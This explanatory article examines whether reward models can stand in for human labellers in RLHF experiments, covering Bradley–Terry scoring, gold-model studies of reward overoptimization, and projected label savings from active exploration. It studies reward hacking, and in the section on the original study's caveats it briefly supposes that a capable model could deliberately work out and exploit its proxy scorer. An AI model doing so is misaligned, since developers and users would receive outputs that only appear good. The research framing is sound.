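# How Far Reward Models Can Stand In for People in Human-Feedback Experiments

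## What does it mean for a reward model to play the human?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt, and mostly for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. A clear explanation or a kind tone, for example, is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that a main reason the method works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to continue passages from a large body of text.

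Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so much RLHF research is done without them. A researcher who wants to know whether a new method learns from fewer judgments has another model, called a simulator, supply the judgments instead of people. The simulator is often a reward model, which is trained on people's past comparisons to give each response a score that predicts which response people prefer. The results describe how the method learns from the simulator. The question of transfer is whether they also hold when people give the feedback.

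### The steps of RLHF

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described the procedure in a form that later work has largely kept. The prompts were Reddit posts and the responses were short summaries. The process starts with a language model that can already do the task passably. Because the model picks each next word partly at random, the same prompt can yield two different responses. A person reads both and chooses the better one, and this choice is recorded as a label.

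Once they have enough labels, the developers train the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a small final layer added to output a single number as the score. They then begin reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody reads the responses at this stage, so a modest number of labels can support training on many more responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the language model produced two million responses during reinforcement learning, while people made 60,000 choices for the summarization tasks and as few as 5,000 for the style tasks. At the end, people compare the trained language model's responses with reference responses.

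Developers can collect all the labels in advance, on responses from the starting model (offline), or keep collecting them as the model changes (online). Some methods also use active selection. Instead of drawing prompts or response pairs at random, they try to choose the ones whose labels will improve the reward model most.

### From choices to scores

A label records only which response won. To get from wins to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

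P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same answer, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

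Training uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. For each label, the algorithm computes the probability of the person's choice under the current scores and takes its negative logarithm as the loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Lowering the average loss over all labels moves the scores towards values that make the observed choices likely.

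The formula assumes that one number per response is enough to account for people's choices. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, lists honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model compresses into that number, along with the labeller's culture and the interface on the screen. A probability of 0.73 might mean that everyone hesitates and leans towards A, or that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. The formula can't distinguish these cases. It also implies near-certainty when the gap in scores is large, but people make mistakes even on easy questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that a person answers at random one time in ten, so the predicted probability never rises above 0.95.

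### Measuring the result

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. Best-of-n is simple, and researchers often compare more elaborate methods with it.

Researchers use the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) to measure how far either procedure has moved a model's outputs from where they started. For each response from the trained model, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and take the natural logarithm. The average over many responses is the KL distance, measured in nats. At a distance of 1 nat, the trained model's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were before training. For best-of-n, researchers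 use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The distance matters because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL distance. The penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind that people had labelled. Without such a restraint, training can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has started to fall.

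Researchers usually measure quality by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats a reference model's response to the same prompt. A model that is as good as its reference has a win rate of 50 percent. When the judge is a reward model, researchers can average the Bradley–Terry win probabilities instead of counting individual choices.

Label savings are the number of labels a baseline needs to reach a chosen level of performance, divided by the number a new method needs to reach the same level. If the baseline needs 50,000 labels to reach a win rate of 60 percent and the new method needs 10,000, the label savings are fivefold. The savings could be quite different at a win rate of 65 percent.

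### Three jobs for a simulator

A simulator can replace people at three points in this process. It can label the training pairs, guide development, and score the finished model. Guiding development means choosing among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and hyperparameters (values that developers set, such as the size of each adjustment).

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how to learn from fewer labels, used one simulator to label training data, select a checkpoint and evaluate the results. The simulator was a reward model built on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers set aside 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for the final evaluation. For each training prompt, a smaller language model from Google's Gemma family generated two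 responses. The simulator scored both, the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability determined the label. For the offline baseline, the researchers saved the parameters every 160 steps and kept the version with the highest win rate on the development prompts. The simulator provided the win rates for both this selection and the final evaluation.

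Separate sets of prompts guard against a model that does well only on the prompts it was trained on, but not against one that has learned the simulator's quirks, because the quirks are the same in all three sets. Ziegler and colleagues saw a version of this problem with human judges. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of workers who had labelled its training data, since a good result would show that the model had fitted those workers' judgments, not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about. The problem is worse when a single reward model does all three jobs, because it can't provide the differing judgments that a pool of workers can.

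A stand-in can do one of these jobs while people do another. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of chat models from Meta. Meta trained reward models on human annotations and used their scores to pick the best of several candidate models, to save money and time. It then had people evaluate the major versions. In some experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors supplied the labels and the score built into the task measured the outcome.

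Readers therefore learn little from the fact that a study used a simulator unless they also know which jobs it did. A simulator that only picks checkpoints may discard the version people would have liked best, but a human evaluation at the end still gives a valid measure of the version it kept. If people provide the labels and the simulator does the scoring, the model is trained on real human feedback, but the scores may not match people's judgments. If the simulator does every job, no step of the experiment itself would reveal a disagreement with people.

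### Three kinds of simulator

The earliest simulators in modern RLHF were programs that looked up a known score. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with Atari games and simulated robots, used a "synthetic oracle" that compared two short clips of play and picked the one that had earned more reward. The reward therefore defines the right answer. The oracle does not model a person, who sees only the clip and may judge it by something other than points.

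Text has no built-in score, so work on language models needed a simulator learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Their "mock labeler" always chose the passage with the more positive sentiment, and they asked how many such choices the method needed, an early form of the question about label savings. A sentiment classifier does not model preferences in general, so later work took a large reward model trained on people's comparisons and treated it as the true preference within the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used such a model, called a gold model, to study overoptimization. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a second reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. The researchers then optimize against the proxy and track the gold score.

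The most recent kind is a language model given written instructions to compare two responses. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for simulated RLHF research, uses this kind. It doesn't need to be trained on comparisons for this task, and researchers who use it for grading call it an LLM judge. It has not replaced the older kind, as the 2026 DeepMind study shows.

Language models also label training data outside these experiments. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares responses using written principles, and developers train their product on those comparisons. Dubois and colleagues distinguish the two uses by purpose. Developers who use AI feedback to build an assistant want the best labels they can get, whether or not a person would have given the same ones. A simulator has to resemble people, including in their inconsistency.

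Researchers who use a reward model must also choose how to turn its scores into labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so a response scoring 1.2 beats one scoring 0.2 every time. Under the random draw in the DeepMind study, it wins 73 times in 100. A method that learns quickly from labels produced by the first rule may need many more labels produced by the second.

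### Why researchers use them

The most obvious reason to use a reward model in place of people is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading language model costs less than a cent. For 200,000 labels, that is about $200,000 or more for people and less than $2,000 for the language model. Online methods widen the gap because each change to the method changes the responses the model generates, so the researcher has to buy labels for the new pairs. Asghari and colleagues developed all four of the methods they compared by trial and error. Their online methods could adjust the model after every 64 labels, so with human labelers they would have to pause 3,125 times over 200,000 prompts.

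Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference accurately takes many labels, that the effects of interest are small, and that fitting a curve requires measurements at many points. A win rate near 50 percent, estimated from 1,000 independent human choices, has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.5 percentage points takes 10,000 choices, so a curve with twenty points measured that precisely takes 200,000, not counting the labels needed for training.

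A fixed simulator also gives the same scores to the same responses next year or in another laboratory, whereas people's preferences, as Lambert notes, drift even while they are labelling. Knowing the true reward also allows researchers to make checks that are otherwise impossible. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, could calculate the best possible policy under their mock labeler and compare the trained model with it.

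None of this makes a simulator resemble a person. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are "more likely to carry over to real human choices" because their simulator is much larger than the models they train, so its choices reflect more complex behaviour than those models have. This addresses the danger that the task is too easy because the trained model can simply reproduce the simulator, but it leaves open whether the simulator is complex in the ways that people are.

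### Four kinds of conclusion

Simulated experiments support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that an effect exists, for instance that a proxy model can be optimized too far. For this claim to transfer, the mechanism behind the effect must also operate when people give the labels, but the simulation's numbers can all be wrong.

A claim that method A beats method B requires more of the simulator, though it can hold despite considerable error. If the simulator overrates every response by the same amount, the ranking does not change. The ranking can change if the simulator favors long answers and method A produces them. Dubois and colleagues set out to preserve rankings, so they would count their simulator a success if it ordered methods the same way as a parallel experiment with people.

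Even if a reward model ranks methods perfectly, it may misjudge how far apart they are. If two methods have simulated win rates of 60 and 70 percent, but people would give them 54 and 57, the order is right but the advantage is three points instead of ten. Anyone deciding whether the better method is worth the extra computation needs an accurate estimate of that gap.

Claims about how many labels a method needs are the most sensitive to simulator error, because a small error in win rate can become a large error in the number of labels. Suppose that each doubling of the labels raises the baseline's win rate by one point, and that the new method does as well with 10,000 labels as the baseline does with 80,000, an eightfold reduction. If people would rate the new method one point lower than the simulator does, but rate the baseline the same, the baseline needs only 40,000 labels to match it,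 and the reduction is fourfold. If they would rate it two points lower, the reduction is twofold. The same error in win rate distorts the result more when the baseline improves more slowly with added labels.

If people's labels are noisier than the simulator's, both methods will need more labels, and the savings will stay the same only if both slow down by the same factor. They may not, because active selection often looks for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, and people may well disagree with one another about those pairs.

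## What have gold-model experiments shown about overoptimization?

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-model experiment because measuring overoptimization with people would have taken too many labels. Others have since reused the design with different models, noisier labels and different training methods. Most of the evidence about when overoptimization starts and how bad it gets now comes from one model's scores of another model's outputs.

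### The original experiment

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on people's comparisons of responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of prompts, which were written instructions for a wide range of language tasks. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers kept 10,000 labels for testing and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model, just as any reward model is presumably simpler than the people it imitates.

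The researchers then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. To make the scores comparable, they shifted the scores so the starting model averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores so one point equalled one standard deviation.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among ten responses picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose among a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts vary erratically, and the gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

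### Two curves

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the average gold score R for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise more steeply, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse.

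The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that it predicted results the researchers had not yet seen. They chose its form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the curve. The reinforcement-learning curve passed a weaker test. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they had already seen all the data when they chose its form.

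A KL distance that is safe for one optimization method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, but it overoptimized more slowly per nat. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The model settled at a smaller distance, but the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their hyperparameters.

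### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing the responses with the highest proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to be positive. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never goes down. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score on average.

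Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will lead to answers far longer than anyone wants. They attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α to noise, and most of β to these failures outside the training data.

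This explanation also applies to human labels, because a proxy trained on a limited sample of people's choices has the same weakness. That is a good reason to expect overoptimization with people too, and Dubois and colleagues did observe it. There is less reason to expect the values of α and β to transfer, since they depend on how hard the labeller's preferences are to learn.

### Larger proxies and more labels

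Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all proxy sizes, and β fell as the proxies grew. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance.

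More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the constants changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Below about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size barely beat chance. After training on 2,000 labels, their loss averaged 0.686, compared with 0.693 (ln 2) for a reward model that gives every response the same score. With 8,000 labels, the proxies' average loss fell to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 labels gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, so too few labels, rather than too few training steps, limited the proxies.

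The threshold of 2,000 does not establish a minimum for projects with human labellers. Larger proxies did not cross it much earlier than smaller ones, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers say this finding may be an artifact of their setup. Their labels also contained no random error.

### The error that the gold score leaves out

Suppose that people could score responses on the same scale as the two models. The proxy's total error would then have two parts:

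human − proxy = (human − gold) + (gold − proxy)

A gold-model experiment measures only gold − proxy. It treats human − gold as zero by definition, although the gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited number of human choices. For example, on the riddle about the holes, the response with the highest proxy score among 30,000 was a statement about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement, though hardly anyone who knows the riddle would agree.

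This invented example shows how much the missing part can matter. The gold score under best-of-n is R = d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25. Human approval falls short of the gold score by a further 0.1d², because optimization also finds responses that the gold model overrates. Human approval is therefore d(1 − 0.3d), which peaks at d = 1.67, a KL distance of 2.8. The table also assumes that the proxy score equals d, since proxy scores in the original experiment rose roughly in proportion to d.

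| d | KL distance | Responses sampled (n) | Proxy score | Gold score | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 1.67 | 2.78 | 43 | 1.67 | 1.111 | 0.833 |
| 2.50 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.250 | 0.625 |
| 3.33 | 11.1 | 180,000 | 3.33 | 1.111 | 0.000 |

A developer who stopped optimizing where the gold score peaks would get a model that people score at 0.625, a quarter below the 0.833 they would give the best version. At d = 3.33, the gold score is still close to its peak, but people like the responses no more than the starting model's.

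The damage depends on how the human–gold error grows. If people rated every response lower than the gold model did by the same amount, or if their approval rose exactly half as fast as the gold score, the peak would stay at d = 2.5. The best stopping point moves when the error grows faster or slower than the gold score.

More labels can make this worse. Suppose that a larger set of gold labels halves the proxy's β from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the human–gold error at 0.1d². The gold score now peaks at d = 5 and reaches 2.5, twice its previous peak, but human approval at that point is 2.5 − 2.5, or zero. The extra labels could still benefit people, because the maximum of human approval rises from 0.833 to 1.25, but someone would have to stop the optimization at d = 2.5, while the gold score is still rising.

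Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. This mismatch would remain even if people did the labelling, because labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to match their intent. They also warn that the results may not transfer because reward models are correlated. Their gold model and proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so the proxies may have learned the gold model's preferences more easily than they would have learned people's. In that case, even the gold–proxy error would be too small.

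Their last caveat is that a capable enough model might work out how the proxy scores responses and deliberately exploit it. The models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and the researchers advise caution in extrapolating their curves to stronger ones. The later gold-model experiments below used language models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether more capable models would do it.

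### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method. These methods adjust the language model directly, making the preferred response in each labelled pair more likely relative to the other. They have no proxy score to maximize, so it was not obvious that they would overoptimize.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using three of these algorithms and seven strengths of KL restraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL distance grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak restraint, models often did best after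 seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms.

This design is useful because, unlike in the original, the labeller and the judge were different. People had labelled the training pairs, and GPT-4 judged the outcome. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well with win rates in place of gold scores, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a constant, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the rise and fall but doesn't show which formula is better.

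### Attempts to prevent it

One proxy's exploitable errors may not appear in others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five proxies on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm. Because people often disagree, the researchers ran the experiment both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped.

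The experiments ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. Ensembles of proxy reward models achieved a final gold score about 30 percent higher than single proxies with clean labels, and about 75 percent higher when some labels were flipped. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated overoptimization in both cases, but plain averaging still led to it when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

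These results address the worry that overoptimization research relies on unrealistically clean labels, at least for random errors. They don't address the human–gold error. Five proxies trained on the same gold model's labels will tend to disagree where those labels leave the right answer uncertain. But they can all learn the same mistake where the gold model is consistently wrong about what people prefer, and their agreement will then wrongly suggest that their scores are reliable.

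Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the same mismatch between the responses a reward model learned from and those it later scores. They show that even unlimited labels on the old responses would not necessarily solve the problem. If a reward model is too simple to match the labeller exactly, the scoring that best fits the old responses is generally not the one that best fits the new responses.

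Ackermann and colleagues' remedy needs no new labels. They pause training, retrain the reward model with extra weight on the labelled pairs that the current language model would be more likely to produce, and continue. In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter language model and an 8-billion-parameter gold model, this raised the win rate from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest language model instead of the original one, which accounts for part of the gain. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the full method. The improvement was similar, from 57.0 to 70.4 percent, when they replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano. This makes it less likely that the method exploits one reward model's peculiarities, although GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged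 the results.

In these experiments, DPO and a variant of it did better than reinforcement learning when there were few labels, but did worse when there were more. A comparison at a single label count could therefore favour either approach.

The more obvious remedy is to collect fresh labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to k rounds, each with a new reward model and an equal share of the total distance d:

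R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Using k rounds instead of one adds a benefit of βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds without assuming fixed constants. They combined the AlpacaFarm gold model with a 410-million-parameter language model and labels for 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried. These diminishing returns agree with the formula, but the experiment is not a clean test of it, because the best results by far came from training each reward model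 on the labels from all rounds so far. The fourth round's reward model therefore had four times as many labels as the first's, and some of the benefit must come from having more labels, not just from having fresh ones.

### Changing the judge

Most of these studies use a single gold model to define success. An experiment on creative writing shows why that matters when comparing methods. For their gold model, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of the pairs held back for testing. They then used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judges, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first.

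The judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model's labels more often, at every size, than the judges that answered immediately. But when the judges supplied feedback for training language models, the immediate judges produced models that scored higher under the same gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, where the judges and language models all had 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the immediate judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 961. The model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end of the main run.

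Agreement on a fixed set of pairs thus poorly predicted what happened under optimization. The gold model's 79 percent is open to the same doubt, because it was measured on stories people had written and training produced stories unlike those. Raychev and colleagues therefore treat the ranking of the two kinds of judge as conditional on their gold model. They repeated part of the comparison with another learned judge, but the result was inconclusive.

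For a small amount of optimization there is evidence from people's own ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. Instead of training a model, they gave progressively more weight to the items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. They prove that for small KL distances the change is approximately

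A√KL + B·KL

This is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with A = α and B = −β. The researchers estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items and predicted the curve for the other 70 percent. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone.

The proof covers almost any proxy and any measure of quality, so it gives a reason to expect the early part of the curve to have the same form for people as for a gold model. For the same reason, finding this form in a simulation is not evidence that the gold model resembles people, because the resemblance would show in the values of A and B. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats, whereas choosing the better of two responses amounts to 0.19. They make no claim about where human ratings would peak, or whether they would fall.

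### How the peak depends on the number of labels

Gao and colleagues left open how the gold score grows with the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula in which the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the smaller of ln M and the KL distance, where M is the number of labels.

The argument makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and they give no information about any others. Even with the exact quality of all 2M, a developer could do no better than pick the best one, which lies at most about √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the average. A KL distance of K nats also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations. The lower limit applies, so a developer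 should let the KL distance grow with ln M, since a larger distance risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes labels.

The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 labels. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxies and clean labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. The slow growth persisted when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels. A curve in ln M never fit much worse, and it fit slightly better for the smallest proxies with noisy labels, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm.

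Aouad and colleagues varied the number of labels, M, in an unusual way. They took 300 pairs from every prompt and added prompts to get more labels, so their smallest dataset has 600 labels from only two prompts, and their largest covers 1,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues instead generated one pair per prompt. A reward model might learn far more from 600 labels spread over 600 prompts than from 600 labels on two. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work any tests with human preferences, or with actual training instead of selecting among existing responses.

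If the logarithm does hold, we can use it to estimate how much simulator error could distort label savings. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), for example, a baseline with 10,000 labels would need about 69,000 to improve its gain by 10 percent. If a gold model overrated a new method's gain by 10 percent, but not the baseline's, the baseline would appear to need almost seven times as many labels as the new method, even if the new method saved none. With a gain proportional to ln M, the same error would make the baseline appear to need two and a half times as many.

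## How many human labels do simulated studies claim to save?

Published estimates range from no savings to a thousandfold. In the DeepMind study, Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000, and projected a thousandfold advantage at a million labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another form of active selection and found that it did no better than drawing pairs at random. Models supplied the labels in both studies.

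### Four training methods

Every method in the DeepMind study started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. The reward models started as copies of it, each with a small scoring network, called a head, added on top. Asghari and colleagues gave the four methods roughly equal numbers of parameters.

Offline RLHF goes through the usual steps once, collecting all its labels on the starting model's responses. After every 400 batches of 64 labels, periodic RLHF retrains both models from their original parameters on all the labels so far, then generates the next responses with the new language model. Online RLHF adjusts both models after every batch. For each prompt, the current language model generates sixteen responses, and the simulator compares two of them drawn at random. Information-directed exploration works like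 online RLHF but picks the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

All four methods update the language model in a similar way. The reward model predicts the probability p that one response beats another, and the update makes that response more likely in proportion to p − 0.5. If p is 0.73, the favored response gets a signal of +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. In this kind of online training, the language model tends to improve for a while and then collapse. Keeping a version from before the collapse, or making smaller updates, avoids this but gives a worse model.

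The researchers instead added a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. With a constant of 0.01, for example, the signals above would become +0.24 and −0.22. They no longer cancel out, so training makes the model's own responses slightly more likely overall. The researchers show that this prevents the collapse, but they don't explain why.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

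A reward model with one head may predict a probability of 0.5 either because the two responses are equally good or because it hasn't learned which is better. Information-directed exploration adds 100 heads to distinguish these cases. Each head combines a fixed random network with a network trained on the labels. Because the random networks differ, the heads tend to agree only where there are enough labels to determine the prediction. The heads share the body of the reward model, so together they increase its size by well under 5 percent.

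Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes the preference probability under each of the 100 heads, then sends the simulator the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. If every head predicts 0.5, the variance is zero and the algorithm skips the pair. If half the heads predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and a label would support one half's prediction over the other's.

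One prompt in the study asks whether a comment about water in food expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing between the high-variance pair involves judging which answer is correct, while choosing between the low-variance pair shows at most a preference in wording.

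### What the tenfold figure combines

Information-directed exploration and offline RLHF differ in much more than how they choose pairs. Offline RLHF never collects labels on the improving model's responses, and it doesn't use the nudge. It also optimizes the language model on random pairs, while the online methods add pairs made up of the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest among sixteen. The online methods repeat this on further prompts that need no labels.

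Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF removes nearly all of these differences, leaving only the choice of pair and the design of the heads. Asghari and colleagues found that giving the other methods a larger head did not improve them, so the gap between those two curves is mostly the gain from active selection. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter issue that reviews the study, periodic and online RLHF both improve on offline RLHF but don't close the gap to information-directed exploration. The researchers give a number only for the combined savings.

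The savings from learning online and from active selection multiply. Offline RLHF needs 200,000 labels to reach the win rate that information-directed exploration reaches with 20,000. If online RLHF needed 50,000, learning online would account for a fourfold saving and active selection for the other 2.5-fold. If it needed 100,000, the split would be twofold and fivefold. A developer who already trains online can expect only the saving from active selection.

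### From tenfold to a thousandfold

To project the savings beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of offline RLHF and information-directed exploration:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50 percent, and b determines how fast the win rate approaches 100 percent. With b = 0.1, for example, ten times as many labels close about a fifth of the gap between the win rate and 100 percent.

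Let a₁ and b₁ describe the new method and a₂ and b₂ the baseline. The new method with n labels and the baseline with m labels have the same win rate when

(n/a₁)^b₁ = (m/a₂)^b₂

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the label savings:

m/n = C · n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)

where C = a₂/a₁^(b₁/b₂) does not depend on n. The growth of the savings depends only on the ratio of the exponents. If the exponents are equal, the savings stay the same however many labels there are. If b₁ is twice b₂, the savings double whenever the labels double.

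As the number of labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the projected saving grows 100-fold, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000. So b₁/b₂ − 1 must be ln 100/ln 50, or about 1.18, which makes b₁/b₂ about 2.2. The table keeps the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and varies b₁/b₂.

| b₁/b₂ | Savings at 1 million labels | Labels the baseline would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 10 million |
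| 1.5 | 71-fold | 71 million |
| 1.8 | 230-fold | 230 million |
| 2.0 | 500-fold | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000-fold | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500-fold | 3.5 billion |

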